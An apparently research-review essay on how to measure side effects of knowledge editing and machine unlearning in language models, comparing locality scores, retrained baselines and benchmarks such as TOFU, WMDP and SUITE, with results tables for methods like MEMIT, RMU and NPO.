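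*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defined locality as the rate at which predictions on unrelated inputs stay the same. An unedited model scores 100 per cent by definition, whereas it scores below 100 per cent on CounterFact's usual measure. Locality can also be measured this way where no correct answer exists. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements, for example so that a model associates neglecting one's duties with autonomy instead of irresponsibility. It first checked whether responses to neighbouring prompts stayed the same, then switched to the absolute difference in token probabilities, which also detects small shifts.

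Recent papers differ in how much an edit must leave unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) counts any deviation in the response as a violation, *KLOD* reports the share of predicted tokens that match, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) requires an editor to maintain the original output distribution. Scoring against the dataset's answers also remains common. Huang and colleagues use it for their main results on CounterFact and the question-answering dataset ZsRE.

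### Questions the model already got wrong

The most detailed case against answer-based scoring comes from Liu and colleagues in their January 2026 paper on edit locality. They examine three such scores:

- Exact-answer accuracy requires the model to generate the dataset's answer word for word, so "MIT" fails if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
- Token accuracy feeds the dataset's answer to the model and counts how many of its tokens the model ranks first. Once the model has seen "Massachusetts", it will probably predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.
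- Contrastive accuracy is CounterFact's usual score, which only requires the model to prefer the old answer to the edit's new one.

To test how well these scores reflect what a model knows, they had an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 of ZsRE's specificity questions. GPT-5 nano judged that only about 33 per cent of the replies agreed with the dataset. Even those replies had an exact-answer accuracy of just 0.5 per cent, because they almost never matched the dataset's wording. Token accuracy was 40.6 per cent for replies that agreed with the dataset and 37.6 per cent for those that did not, so it gives very little information about whether the model knew the answer.

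On CounterFact data, 51 per cent of the replies agreed. Contrastive accuracy was 97.6 per cent for the questions where they agreed and still 81.2 per cent for the rest. An edit cannot destroy knowledge the model never had, so many questions in both datasets are poor tests of whether an edit destroyed knowledge.

A tester can fix part of this by discarding questions that the model got wrong before the edit, as Cohen and colleagues did in RippleEdits. Huang and colleagues make a similar compromise in their rate of broken facts, counting a fact as broken only if the model had it right before the edit and wrong afterwards. But they divide by all the facts that should have stayed, including those the model never knew. If a model knew only a third of the facts and the edit broke all of those, the rate would be 33 per cent. It would be better to divide by the number of facts the model knew before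 the edit.

Neither version can detect a change on a question the model previously got wrong. If a model used to say it did not know the safe dose of a drug and now gives a dangerous figure, neither answer matches the reference, and the tester may already have discarded the question.

### Top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues propose to drop the reference answer and compare the two models' predictions at the last token of the question. They use KL divergence, together with a score that is easier to read. Let S_k be the set of the k most likely next tokens. Then

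$$\text{overlap}_k=\frac{|S_k(\text{before})\cap S_k(\text{after})|}{k}$$

If the two models share three of their five most likely tokens, the top-5 overlap is 60 per cent. For k = 1, the average overlap is the share of questions on which the most likely token stayed the same.

The overlap ignores probabilities, so it can miss an important change or exaggerate a harmless one. If "Paris" and "Rome" swap first and second place, the top-5 overlap stays at 100 per cent, although the model now gives a different answer. If "Paris" keeps a probability of 0.999, the other nine tokens in the top ten share at most 0.001, and harmless changes in which tokens fill those nine places can lower the top-10 overlap a lot. KL divergence would reflect the swap but change little in the second case, so it makes sense to report both measures.

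### Varying the preservation penalty

Liu and colleagues then tested whether each score changes when an edit disturbs the model more. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once and varied the weight λ of its preservation term by four orders of magnitude. A smaller λ lets the edits disturb the model more. The table shows their results for Llama 3 on CounterFact data. Every column except the last is in per cent.

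| λ | Exact-answer accuracy | Contrastive accuracy | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

Contrastive accuracy ranged only from 87.1 to 89.7 per cent, while top-1 overlap ranged from 74.1 to 95.4 per cent. With the usual λ of 15,000, the edits changed the most likely next token on nearly a quarter of the questions, but someone reading the contrastive score would conclude that specificity had fallen by less than two points.

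Contrastive accuracy put the five edited models in the right order. Its rank correlation with the size of the disturbance was 0.87, and the only pair out of order was the unedited model and the most cautious edit. So the score is insensitive here, but not random. It was much more sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it fell from 85.5 to 68.5 per cent as λ decreased and ranked all the models correctly.

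A worse problem with exact-answer accuracy is that, on ZsRE, it rose as the edits disturbed the model more, from 0.2 per cent for the unedited model to around 5 per cent at the three weakest settings. The published correlations with the disturbance leave out the sign, so this one appears as 0.73. Token accuracy also rose, from 38.5 to about 43 per cent. A developer who chose λ by either score would have picked weak protection.

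### Ten editing methods and the RLedit case

Liu and colleagues also compared ten editing methods. The table shows some of their ZsRE results for Llama 3, in per cent except for the last column. "Edits made" is the token-level success rate on the edited questions, which the unedited model already gets partly right.

| Method | Edits made | Exact-answer accuracy | Token accuracy | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
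|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.1 | 0.2 | 38.6 | 100 | 0 |
| WISE | 40.6 | 0.1 | 39.3 | 53.1 | 1.75 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 5.1 | 43.3 | 46.0 | 0.59 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 6.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 | 0.92 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 10.0 | 48.0 | 13.8 | 2.19 |
| RLedit | 71.0 | 5.0 | 36.7 | 1.65 | 3.51 |

RLedit trains a separate network to produce the weight changes. It raised the model's exact-answer accuracy on questions unrelated to the edits from 0.2 to 5.0 per cent and barely lowered its token accuracy. But the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 1.65 per cent of the questions.

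Some of that change may be stylistic. The unedited model often agreed with the dataset in substance but hardly ever matched its wording, probably because it answers in full sentences. Two thousand edits with short answers could train it to answer briefly. A model that switches from "The actor was Hugo Weaving" to "Hugo Weaving" gains an exact match and loses its top-1 overlap, although its knowledge is intact. AdaEdit's results fit this explanation well, since it had the highest exact-answer accuracy of the ten methods and one of the lowest overlaps.

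Style alone cannot explain RLedit's results. On CounterFact data, where most prompts are sentences to complete, its contrastive accuracy fell from 89.3 to 49.2 per cent, its exact-answer accuracy halved, and its top-1 overlap was 2.57 per cent. All the scores on CounterFact show serious damage. RLedit probably did serious damage on ZsRE too, but neither kind of score shows how much of the change there was harmful.

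Another limit of comparing with the earlier model is that an editor that does nothing would get a perfect score. In the table, WISE had the highest top-1 overlap on both datasets, but it made very few of the requested edits. Its KL divergence on ZsRE was also about three times MEMIT's, which suggests that it left the answers to many questions alone and changed others drastically.

### How strong is the case for before-and-after scores?

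Liu and colleagues expected a good score to rank the methods similarly on both datasets, since a method's tendency to cause side effects should not depend much on the dataset. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.82 for the before-and-after scores and 0.10 for the answer-based ones. The pattern was similar for GPT-2-XL (0.62 and 0.11) and Qwen (0.72 and −0.18).

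The comparison is somewhat unfair to the answer-based scores. ZsRE has no contrastive answers, so one of the two correlations behind the 0.10 compares contrastive accuracy on CounterFact with token accuracy on ZsRE, a different measurement. Six of the ten methods were also within 0.7 points of each other in contrastive accuracy, so small fluctuations could easily reorder them. Even a score that measured only how much each method changes the style of the replies might rank the methods consistently, so consistent rankings do not show that a score measures damage.

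The experiment with λ has a similar weakness. MEMIT's preservation term also uses the earlier model as its baseline, so it is unsurprising that a comparison with that model's predictions follows the penalty more closely than a comparison with correct answers does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty's strength does not determine specificity on its own, and that reading only the last token of the question misses much of what happens in a longer reply. They did not test whether a lower overlap means worse answers for users.

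Other results support the narrower claim that before-and-after scores are more sensitive. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) edited Llama 3 with several methods and found that the worst lowered accuracy on MMLU by only 1.17 per cent. Comparing outputs before and after editing showed clear differences between the methods. But the two tests used different questions, so the baseline may explain only part of the contrast. Huang and colleagues adopted Liu and colleagues' scores and got nearly the same top-1 overlaps on CounterFact, 77.4 per cent for MEMIT and 71.4 per cent for AlphaEdit.

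A more convincing validation would have people grade each changed reply as better, worse or equivalent, then check which score best predicts how many got worse. Testers can also routinely compare replies with the earlier model's and grade only those that changed. Grading would show whether an overlap of 46 per cent reflects lost knowledge or shorter sentences. The comparison should cover the full replies, not only their first tokens.

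### A model trained without the removed data

When a developer removes training data, some other answers should get worse, but comparing the edited model with correct answers or with the earlier model does not show how much worse. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now remove their influence. If the traces made the model better at mathematics in general, it should lose that improvement. In either comparison, the loss would look like damage.

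The natural baseline is a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Yoon and colleagues define approximate unlearning by

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal L(\Theta'),\,\mathcal L(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

where Θ′ is the edited model, Θ_R is the retrained one, and τ is the permitted difference. The symbol 𝓛 stands for the distribution of models over many training runs, because the random starting weights and the order of the data make each run come out differently. A tester should therefore not expect a difference of zero from any single retrained model. Even perfect unlearning would differ from it about as much as a second retraining run would.

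This baseline can also show that an edit removed too much. If other documents contain the same information, the retrained model will still answer some of the forget set's questions correctly. An edited model that refuses to answer any of them scores very well on a test that rewards failure, but it doesn't match the retrained model.

Triantafillou and colleagues use a quantity called cross-influence to describe how far removal should spread. For a training example i and a different example j, it is

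$$\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}\big[f(x_j)=y_j\big]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}\big[f(x_j)=y_j\big]$$

where A(D) is the result of training on the data D. Suppose models trained on all the data answer question j correctly in 90 per cent of runs, and models trained without example i do so in 60 per cent. The cross-influence is 0.3, so removing i should lower the success rate on j by 30 points. If the rate falls by 50 points instead, only the extra 20 are damage. If it does not fall at all, some of the example's influence remains.

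### Two retrained models for two goals

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes particular examples, from unlearning, which removes a whole concept. Each needs a different retrained baseline. The baseline for untraining is a model trained without the forget set, while the baseline for unlearning is a model trained without any example of the concept, including those not listed in the forget set.

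Suppose a hospital's asthma leaflets were in a model's training data, and the forget set consists of those leaflets. One developer wants to delete the leaflets, and another wants to remove all knowledge of asthma. If the edited model can no longer answer a question, the verdict depends on the goal:

| Question the edited model now fails | Goal: delete the leaflets | Goal: remove asthma |
|---|---|---|
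| The clinic's phone number, printed only in the leaflets | Intended | Intended |
| How to use an asthma inhaler, explained on many websites | Damage | Intended |
| How a broken bone heals | Damage | Damage |

If everything in the leaflets also appeared elsewhere in the training data, a developer who only wanted to delete the leaflets might not have to change the model at all. In that case the earlier model already behaves like the retrained one, and an edit that made it fail on the leaflets' contents would be a mistake. A developer who wanted to remove the model's knowledge of asthma would still need to make a large change.

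The concept baseline is harder to specify because it requires finding every relevant example. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that this may be impossible in practice, and that some general abilities have no natural set of examples to remove. The forget set also might not come from the model's training data.

They also suggest a counterpart for knowledge editing, a model trained on the desired facts from the start. Such a model would not remove the ambiguity Hase and colleagues described, because whoever wrote its training text would first have to decide which country Obama and Trudeau share. Activation steering changes no training data, so it has no obvious retrained baseline.

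### Why retrained models are scarce

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that outside researchers usually lack the training data as well. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) considers only the removal of private data used in fine-tuning, which takes much less compute to repeat, and still treats the retrained model as typically inaccessible. Besides, a developer who had the retrained model could release it and would not need to unlearn anything.

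Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the data themselves. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, fine-tunes a model on facts about them and then tests how well an unlearning method removes some of the authors. "Retraining" here means fine-tuning the original base model again on the retain set alone. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does this with the same settings as the first fine-tuning. This takes little compute and gives a proper baseline. But the model learned these facts recently and from a small dataset, so a method that removes them cleanly might do more damage when it removes something the model learned from thousands of documents.

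For larger models, Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes as long as the researcher states what they approximate. The researcher could retrain a smaller model or use a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training. Such a checkpoint also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards, so a tester who didn't correct for this would mistake ordinary later learning for leftover influence from the forget set.

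Many evaluations use no retrained model. According to Yoon and colleagues, several later studies ran TOFU without its retrained baseline and counted failure to reproduce the answers as success. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, never had such a baseline, because its aim is to lower accuracy on dangerous subjects, not to delete a particular dataset. That aim is reasonable, and a retrained model might be the wrong standard for it, because a model trained without one set of virology papers could still give dangerous answers learned from others. Retrained models can also invent plausible answers about the missing material, and few developers would want an edited model to do the same.

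Testers who don't have a retrained model usually use the earlier model as the reference for everything outside the target. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, for example, requires the average loss on retained examples to stay within a fixed distance of the original model's. This rule is workable for questions far from the forget set, where a retrained model would probably behave much like the original. It is least reliable for closely related questions, because removing the data should sometimes change their answers.

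## Retained knowledge around unlearned material

Unlearning tends to degrade a model's answers most on questions closely related to the removed material, and many benchmarks contain few such questions. An unlearned model can therefore score well on the usual tests and still fail someone who works in a field close to the removed topic, such as a hospital microbiologist.

### Forget sets and retain sets

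An unlearning benchmark usually has test questions for both the forget set and the retain set. The model should fail the forget questions and still answer the retain questions. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82 per cent used this design.

In most of these benchmarks, the forget and retain sets barely overlap. Each TOFU question is about one invented author, and each author belongs wholly to one set. WMDP's forget questions come from hazardous parts of biology, chemistry and computer security, and its retain questions come from MMLU. A model can therefore get a perfect score by recognising the forget topics and refusing to answer questions about them.

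Thaker and colleagues demonstrated this with a filter that leaves the model unchanged. It searches each TOFU question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and replaces the answer with an apology if it finds one. The filter blocked at least 99.7 per cent of the forget questions and left every retain answer intact. A filter like this can be a sensible safeguard, but it would also block a harmless list of a hundred authors that included one forgotten name. TOFU has no questions that call for such a list, so it cannot detect the problem.

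The published method ECO had a less obvious version of the same flaw. It trains a classifier to recognise forget questions and corrupts the model's input when the classifier detects one. WMDP's test software states the subject before each question, and the word "college" appeared in the subjects of retain questions but not of forget questions. The classifier in the first version of ECO had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the subject statements, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 per cent, worse than guessing.

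### Questions that mix both sets

A real prompt can involve both forgotten and retained material. Thaker and colleagues combined two TOFU questions in each prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model fine-tuned without the forgotten author invents an answer about that author and answers the other question correctly. In their example, a model unlearned by preference optimization, which trains it to prefer replies such as "I don't know", refused to answer either question. ECO answered both correctly.

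Across the whole set, both methods did much worse on retained questions when these were combined with a forgotten one. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the forgotten answers less often, scored about the same either way, but its score on retained questions alone was lower than theirs. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) later built a benchmark of combined questions and found that even simple combinations made unlearned models fail.

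For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues made an even smaller change. They replaced a randomly chosen wrong option in MMLU questions with the name of a virus that appears often in the unlearning data. They dropped questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the virus might have been a valid answer to them. The unedited Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, generally did better on the modified questions, presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out.

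They ran the same test on RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP. RMU trains the model so that text about the removed topic produces activations in a random direction, which the later layers cannot use. On the modified questions, the model's accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to near chance. A variant trained to withstand attacks did even worse. None of these questions requires hazardous knowledge, so RMU's almost normal score on the original MMLU depended on certain words being absent from the questions.

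### Forget-adjacent utility

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, give a formal definition of the ability that RMU loses in such cases. Forget-adjacent utility is a model's average score on harmless questions when the prompt also contains material close to the removed topic:

$$U_{\text{adj}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C_{\text{for}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal T_{\text{adj}}}\big[s\big(f,\,T(x;c),\,y\big)\big]$$

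Here x is a harmless question and y is its correct answer. The added context c comes from material close to the removed topic, and T combines c with the question, for instance by placing c in front of it. On a multiple-choice test, the score s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The added context must not change the question or make its answer harmful. Ordinary utility is the same average without the added context, so subtracting forget-adjacent utility from it gives how much the context lowers the average score.

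In their hardest test, Ling and colleagues put a WMDP question before an MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The accuracy of the RMU-edited model fell from 56.4 to 29.4 per cent, when guessing would give 25. The table shows averages over ten runs for Zephyr-7B, in per cent, and includes the unedited model because a long prefix could distract any model.

| Model | MMLU question alone | After a hazardous-topic question |
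|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RMU, attack-resistant variant | 57.5 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 42.2 |

The prefix lowered the unedited model's score by 2.2 points and the RMU model's by 27, so unlearning accounts for about 25 points of the RMU model's loss. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the same question followed a preface about a biology safety review, it wrote "This is a saaaa".

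The size of the loss depends heavily on what is added to the question, so a single figure for forget-adjacent utility describes only one kind of context. When Ling and colleagues inserted forget-related content into the MMLU questions themselves, RMU scored 52.6 per cent, only about 4 points below its ordinary MMLU score. The unedited model scored 61.1 per cent on the same altered questions, so RMU's actual loss in this test was 8.5 points. In the similar test by Thaker and colleagues, RMU's score fell by 28 points.

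RA², the method the paper introduces, is designed to control where the activations go. RMU only pushes them away from where they were, including those from harmless prompts that share words with the removed topic. RA² instead pulls each activation towards the nearest of 5,000 reference points that come from ordinary text and that the later layers can handle.

To test whether the direction matters, Ling and colleagues reversed the pull and left the rest of the method unchanged. The usual forget and retain scores were nearly the same. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 29.5 per cent with the reversed version and 29.3 with the normal one, and on MMLU it was 57.1 and 56.6. But on MMLU questions that followed a hazardous-topic question, the reversed version scored 24 per cent and the normal one 43, so a developer who saw only the usual scores would not know that the normal version was better.

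The prefix lowered even the better model's score by about 14 points. Such prompts are probably rare in ordinary chat logs, but they would be common in a hospital laboratory or on a company's computer-security team.

### Questions at graded distances

Adding context tests how a model reacts to mentions of the removed topic. A tester can also ask plain questions on subjects increasingly distant from it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called SUITE. One of its four topics is the Challenger disaster, the loss of a space shuttle shortly after launch in 1986. The forget set covers 25 facts about it, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart.

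The retain questions include 16 tiers of related subjects. Tier 0 covers the shuttle apart from the disaster, for example the year of its first flight. Higher tiers move through subjects such as the shuttle Columbia to other accidents and space missions. Three further groups test other kinds of closeness:

- Similar wording: how many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres?
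- Shared words: how deep is the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor?
- General knowledge: in what year was Julius Caesar assassinated?

Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the disaster from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using training data in the style of an older benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model to disfavour the forgotten answers. JensUn++, their own method, trains the model to refuse questions about the target and to keep its original predictions elsewhere.

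| Questions | Unedited | NPO | RMU | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86 | 85 | 84 | 87 |
| Shared words | 70 | 58 | 56 | 70 |
| Similar wording | 36 | 26 | 34 | 36 |
| Tiers 6 to 15 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Tiers 1 to 5 | 36 | 20.8 | 37.6 | 32 |
| Tier 0, the shuttle itself | 44 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Retain score in the older style | 27.7 | 76.5 | 26.1 | 24.1 |

NPO lost one point of general knowledge but more than 40 per cent of its correct answers in tiers 1 to 5. The percentages suggest that these tiers have about 125 questions, in which case correct answers would have fallen from 45 to 26, too large a drop to attribute to chance. Tier 0 seems to have only 25 questions, so its scores are less precise. But RMU and JensUn++ answered none of the tier 0 questions correctly, although both did well on general knowledge and on tiers 1 to 5.

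NPO gave the opposite impression on the older style of test, where its retain score rose from 27.7 to 76.5. That test reused the questions from training, and NPO had been trained on the correct answers.

NPO also removed less of the target than it seemed to. When asked directly, the model still gave 16 per cent of the facts about the disaster. When asked indirect or reversed questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, it gave 96 per cent of them. This count is strict, since a fact counts as retained if any one phrasing elicits it, but it suggests that NPO suppressed answers to certain questions more than it removed the underlying knowledge.

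Some of the other failures were on questions unrelated to spaceflight, such as which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice. The unedited model and JensUn++ correctly answered "L", while every other method gave a wrong or meaningless reply. The word affected RMU's output whenever it began with a capital letter, but not when it was in lower case.

The damage can also reach well beyond the closest tiers. In a later experiment, Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four topics from Ministral, another model with 3 billion weights. With gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the retain data, accuracy fell from 38.7 to 12 per cent on tier 0 and from 58.8 to 38.6 per cent on tiers 11 to 15. The MMLU score, however, rose from 65.3 to 65.6. Part of the difference may come from the format, because SUITE requires written answers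 while MMLU is multiple choice.

### Safe questions beside hazardous ones

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) introduces 100 "boundary" questions each for biology and computer security, which are safe, expert-level questions on topics close to the hazardous ones in WMDP. MMLU contains few questions this close to the removed biology, so its total barely reflects even RMU's collapse in virology. The table shows the biology results for Zephyr-7B, in per cent.

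| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |

RMU lowered scores by about a point on MMLU and three points on general biology, and it halved the number of correct answers on the boundary questions. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, did much worse than RMU on MMLU but better on the boundary questions. It also removed less of the hazardous knowledge, so this comparison does not show that SimNPO has smaller side effects than RMU when both remove the same amount.

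The drop from 98 to 47 per cent needs careful interpretation. A language model wrote the questions, and a human expert checked only those on computer security. Oddly, a small model gets 98 per cent on these supposedly expert questions but only 72 per cent on school and college biology. The questions may contain clues to the right option, and the model may have lost some accuracy because it became less able to use them.

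The questions also copy the style of WMDP. Rinberg and colleagues plotted accuracy against distance from WMDP's biology topics and found that style matters. Every unlearning method they tried on Llama 3 lowered accuracy near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered further away. But accuracy fell far less on even the closest neighbours in their set than on WMDP's own questions, including when the neighbours covered the same topic in a different form. Some of RMU's accuracy loss on the boundary questions may therefore come from their WMDP-like style rather than their subject.

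Not every evaluation finds heavy losses in neighbouring knowledge. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) tested models that take both text and images, and accuracy on neighbouring knowledge stayed between 61.5 and 79.2 per cent in all the unlearned versions. NPO removed the most target knowledge, while direct preference optimization did the least damage to neighbouring knowledge.

### Closeness inside the model

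In these benchmarks, people or language models decided which subjects are close to the target, but the model being edited may organise its knowledge differently. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measured closeness in representation space, where each input is a point whose coordinates are the model's activations. They compared image classifiers that had unlearned some images with classifiers retrained without those images. The two differed most on images close to the deleted ones, a pattern they call localized collateral forgetting.

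A simple case shows why this happens. Take a linear model, which predicts a number from the inner product of its weights θ with an input x. To unlearn a deleted example x_f, gradient ascent repeatedly changes the weights so that the error on x_f grows. Every such change is a multiple of x_f, so it alters the prediction for another input x_q in proportion to the inner product of x_q and x_f. Squaring the error gives, for a large training set,

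$$\text{excess error at } x_q\;\approx\;c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,\,x_f\rangle^2$$

The excess error is relative to the retrained model, σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and c is the same for every x_q. If all the vectors have length 1, an input with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted example has 81 times as much excess error as one with a similarity of 0.1.

Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in a neural network that sorts images into 100 classes. They deleted half of the couch images from its training data. After gradient ascent, overall accuracy on new images was 69.6 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for a network retrained without the deleted images. Accuracy on new images of couches was 31 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent for the retrained network. Another method, influence unlearning, came within 0.6 points of the retrained network overall but lost almost 18 points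 on couches.

Language models seem to behave similarly. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, measured how far each retained question lay from the forget set inside the model, then checked how much the answers changed after unlearning. The answers to the closest questions changed most. The ranking of questions by distance barely changed during training, with a rank correlation of 0.998. A tester could therefore run a large pool of candidate questions through the unedited model and choose the nearest ones before unlearning starts. This would miss inputs outside the pool, but it does not rely on a person's judgment of which subjects are related.

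### How retain data shapes what survives

The damage near the target also depends on the retain data the developer trains on. Peleg and colleagues repeated the Challenger experiment with SUITE's own training data. Besides related topics, this data contains questions about the shuttle itself, questions with similar wording or shared words, and some general knowledge. The table gives the average score on all retain questions; the unedited model scored 51.1.

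| Method | Older style of training data | SUITE training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Better data nearly doubled the score of gradient difference, a bigger effect than most changes of method. This makes sense because if the word "Challenger" appears only in the forget data, nothing in the training separates the disaster from the word. NPO is an exception. Its retain score fell slightly with the new data, but it also forgot far more of the target.

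Xu and colleagues used closeness inside the model to decide which retained examples to train on more often. They gave the nearest example the largest weight and lowered the weights steadily to the ordinary level for examples farther away. When they removed knowledge about famous people from Llama 3, this weighting raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting stayed about the same. Most of the loss remained, since the unedited model had scored 87.6. MMLU scores reflected almost none of this loss, at 63.3 before unlearning and 63.5 and 63.0 after it.

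It is less clear which kind of neighbour protects retained knowledge best. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) removed knowledge about 20 little-known people, such as the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi. They compared direct neighbours, such as facts about Varchi's birthplace, Florence, with indirect ones, such as facts about other Italian historians. Training on indirect neighbours preserved more knowledge on a separate test set, but there were about three times as many of them, so the amount of data could explain the result. The authors recommend a mixture, though a balanced mixture did not clearly do better in their tests.

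The choice of forget data also affects side effects, mostly because it changes how much the model forgets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, ran NPO with several sets of questions about the same famous people. One set lowered the forget score from 0.68 to 0.33 and the neighbour score from 0.69 to 0.40. Another lowered them only to 0.64 and 0.65. MMLU fell from 0.42 to 0.41 in both cases. Testers should therefore compare the side effects of methods at a similar level of forgetting, because an edit that barely removes the target will usually have small side effects.

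### Why training questions cannot also be the test

A developer who trains on retain questions and then tests on them mostly learns whether the training worked. In an extreme example from the Challenger data, NPO's score on the reused questions rose from 27.7 to 76.5, while its score on comparable questions that Peleg and colleagues had kept out of training fell from 36 to 20.8. Like NPO, gradient difference trained on the correct answers and gained on the reused questions in this experiment. RMU and JensUn++, which train only to preserve the original model's behaviour, stayed close to its score.

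Dolgova and Stich give a theoretical reason for the gap. They analyse a linear classifier that unlearns by training on random labels for the deleted examples, together with the correct labels for all the retained ones. Suppose that a new input is the sum of a part r, built from retained examples, and a part u, built from deleted ones. In the limit of long training, its score differs from the retrained model's by

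$$\langle\theta_{\text{unlearned}},\,r+u\rangle-\langle\theta_{\text{retrained}},\,r+u\rangle=-\langle\theta_{\text{retrained}},\,u\rangle$$

For a retained training example, u is zero and so is the difference, but u can be large for a new input close to the deleted material. A test that reuses the retained examples would therefore find no damage, however badly the model did on new questions close to them.

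Testing on the training data is common. TOFU tests models on questions from its training data and on variations of them. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight earlier benchmarks for models that take images and found that none fully separates training from test data for both the forget set and the retain set. In their experiments, models appeared to forget more and retain more when tested on their training data than on new data. The gap was much smaller for text-only questions than for questions with images, because photographs of the same tower can vary more than questions about it. They accept that testing on the training data may be adequate when the goal is to remove an exact string, such as a password.

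Even when the test questions are separate from the training questions, averaging scores over question formats can hide a loss of accuracy on retained subjects. Chew and colleagues ranked a form of gradient difference first for one model. On new questions about retained subjects, that model's accuracy at classifying images fell from 72.3 to 48.5 per cent, while its score for written answers to text questions rose from 68.8 to 81.5, probably because training had taught it how to answer.

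SUITE keeps half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10 for testing and leaves tiers 11 to 15 out of training. Different language models wrote the rephrased questions for training and for testing, so that a model cannot succeed by learning one writer's style. Tuning a method's settings can also overfit them to the test. Peleg and colleagues tuned the settings on the Challenger topic alone, so the results on their other three topics are a fairer test.

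### When nearby loss is intended

A defender of unlearning could reply that much of this loss is intended. Knowledge overlaps, so a model that no longer knows how to do something dangerous should also be worse at the science behind it. Thaker and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks that require low scores on a target and high scores on its neighbours. If the two overlap, a successful edit should lower the neighbour score, and meeting both requirements may be impossible.

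Chew and colleagues derive a minimum cost. Let γ be the amount by which the score on the target has to fall. Under their assumptions, removing knowledge that the model learned in its original training lowers the score on other subjects by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants. This is positive only if γ is greater than 2Kε₀/μ, which their assumptions guarantee. Knowledge added later by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, is different, because the developer can remove it at no cost by restoring the old weights.

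But a method can do more damage than the unavoidable minimum. Unlearning all four SUITE topics from the Llama model with NPO, using SUITE's training data, lowered tier 0 accuracy from 44 to 24 per cent, and the model still revealed 29 per cent of the target facts. With JensUn++, tier 0 accuracy fell only to 38.7 per cent and the model revealed 3 per cent of the target facts. JensUn++ removed more of the target with less damage, so most of NPO's loss on tier 0 was avoidable.

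Overlap also cannot explain why a model answers a question correctly when it is asked alone but fails when a hazardous topic comes up first, because the model still has the knowledge. The same is true of the letters in "Challenger" and of MMLU questions with the name of a virus among the wrong options. Nobody who wanted a safer model would ask for these failures, so testers can count them as damage without deciding where the removed topic ends.

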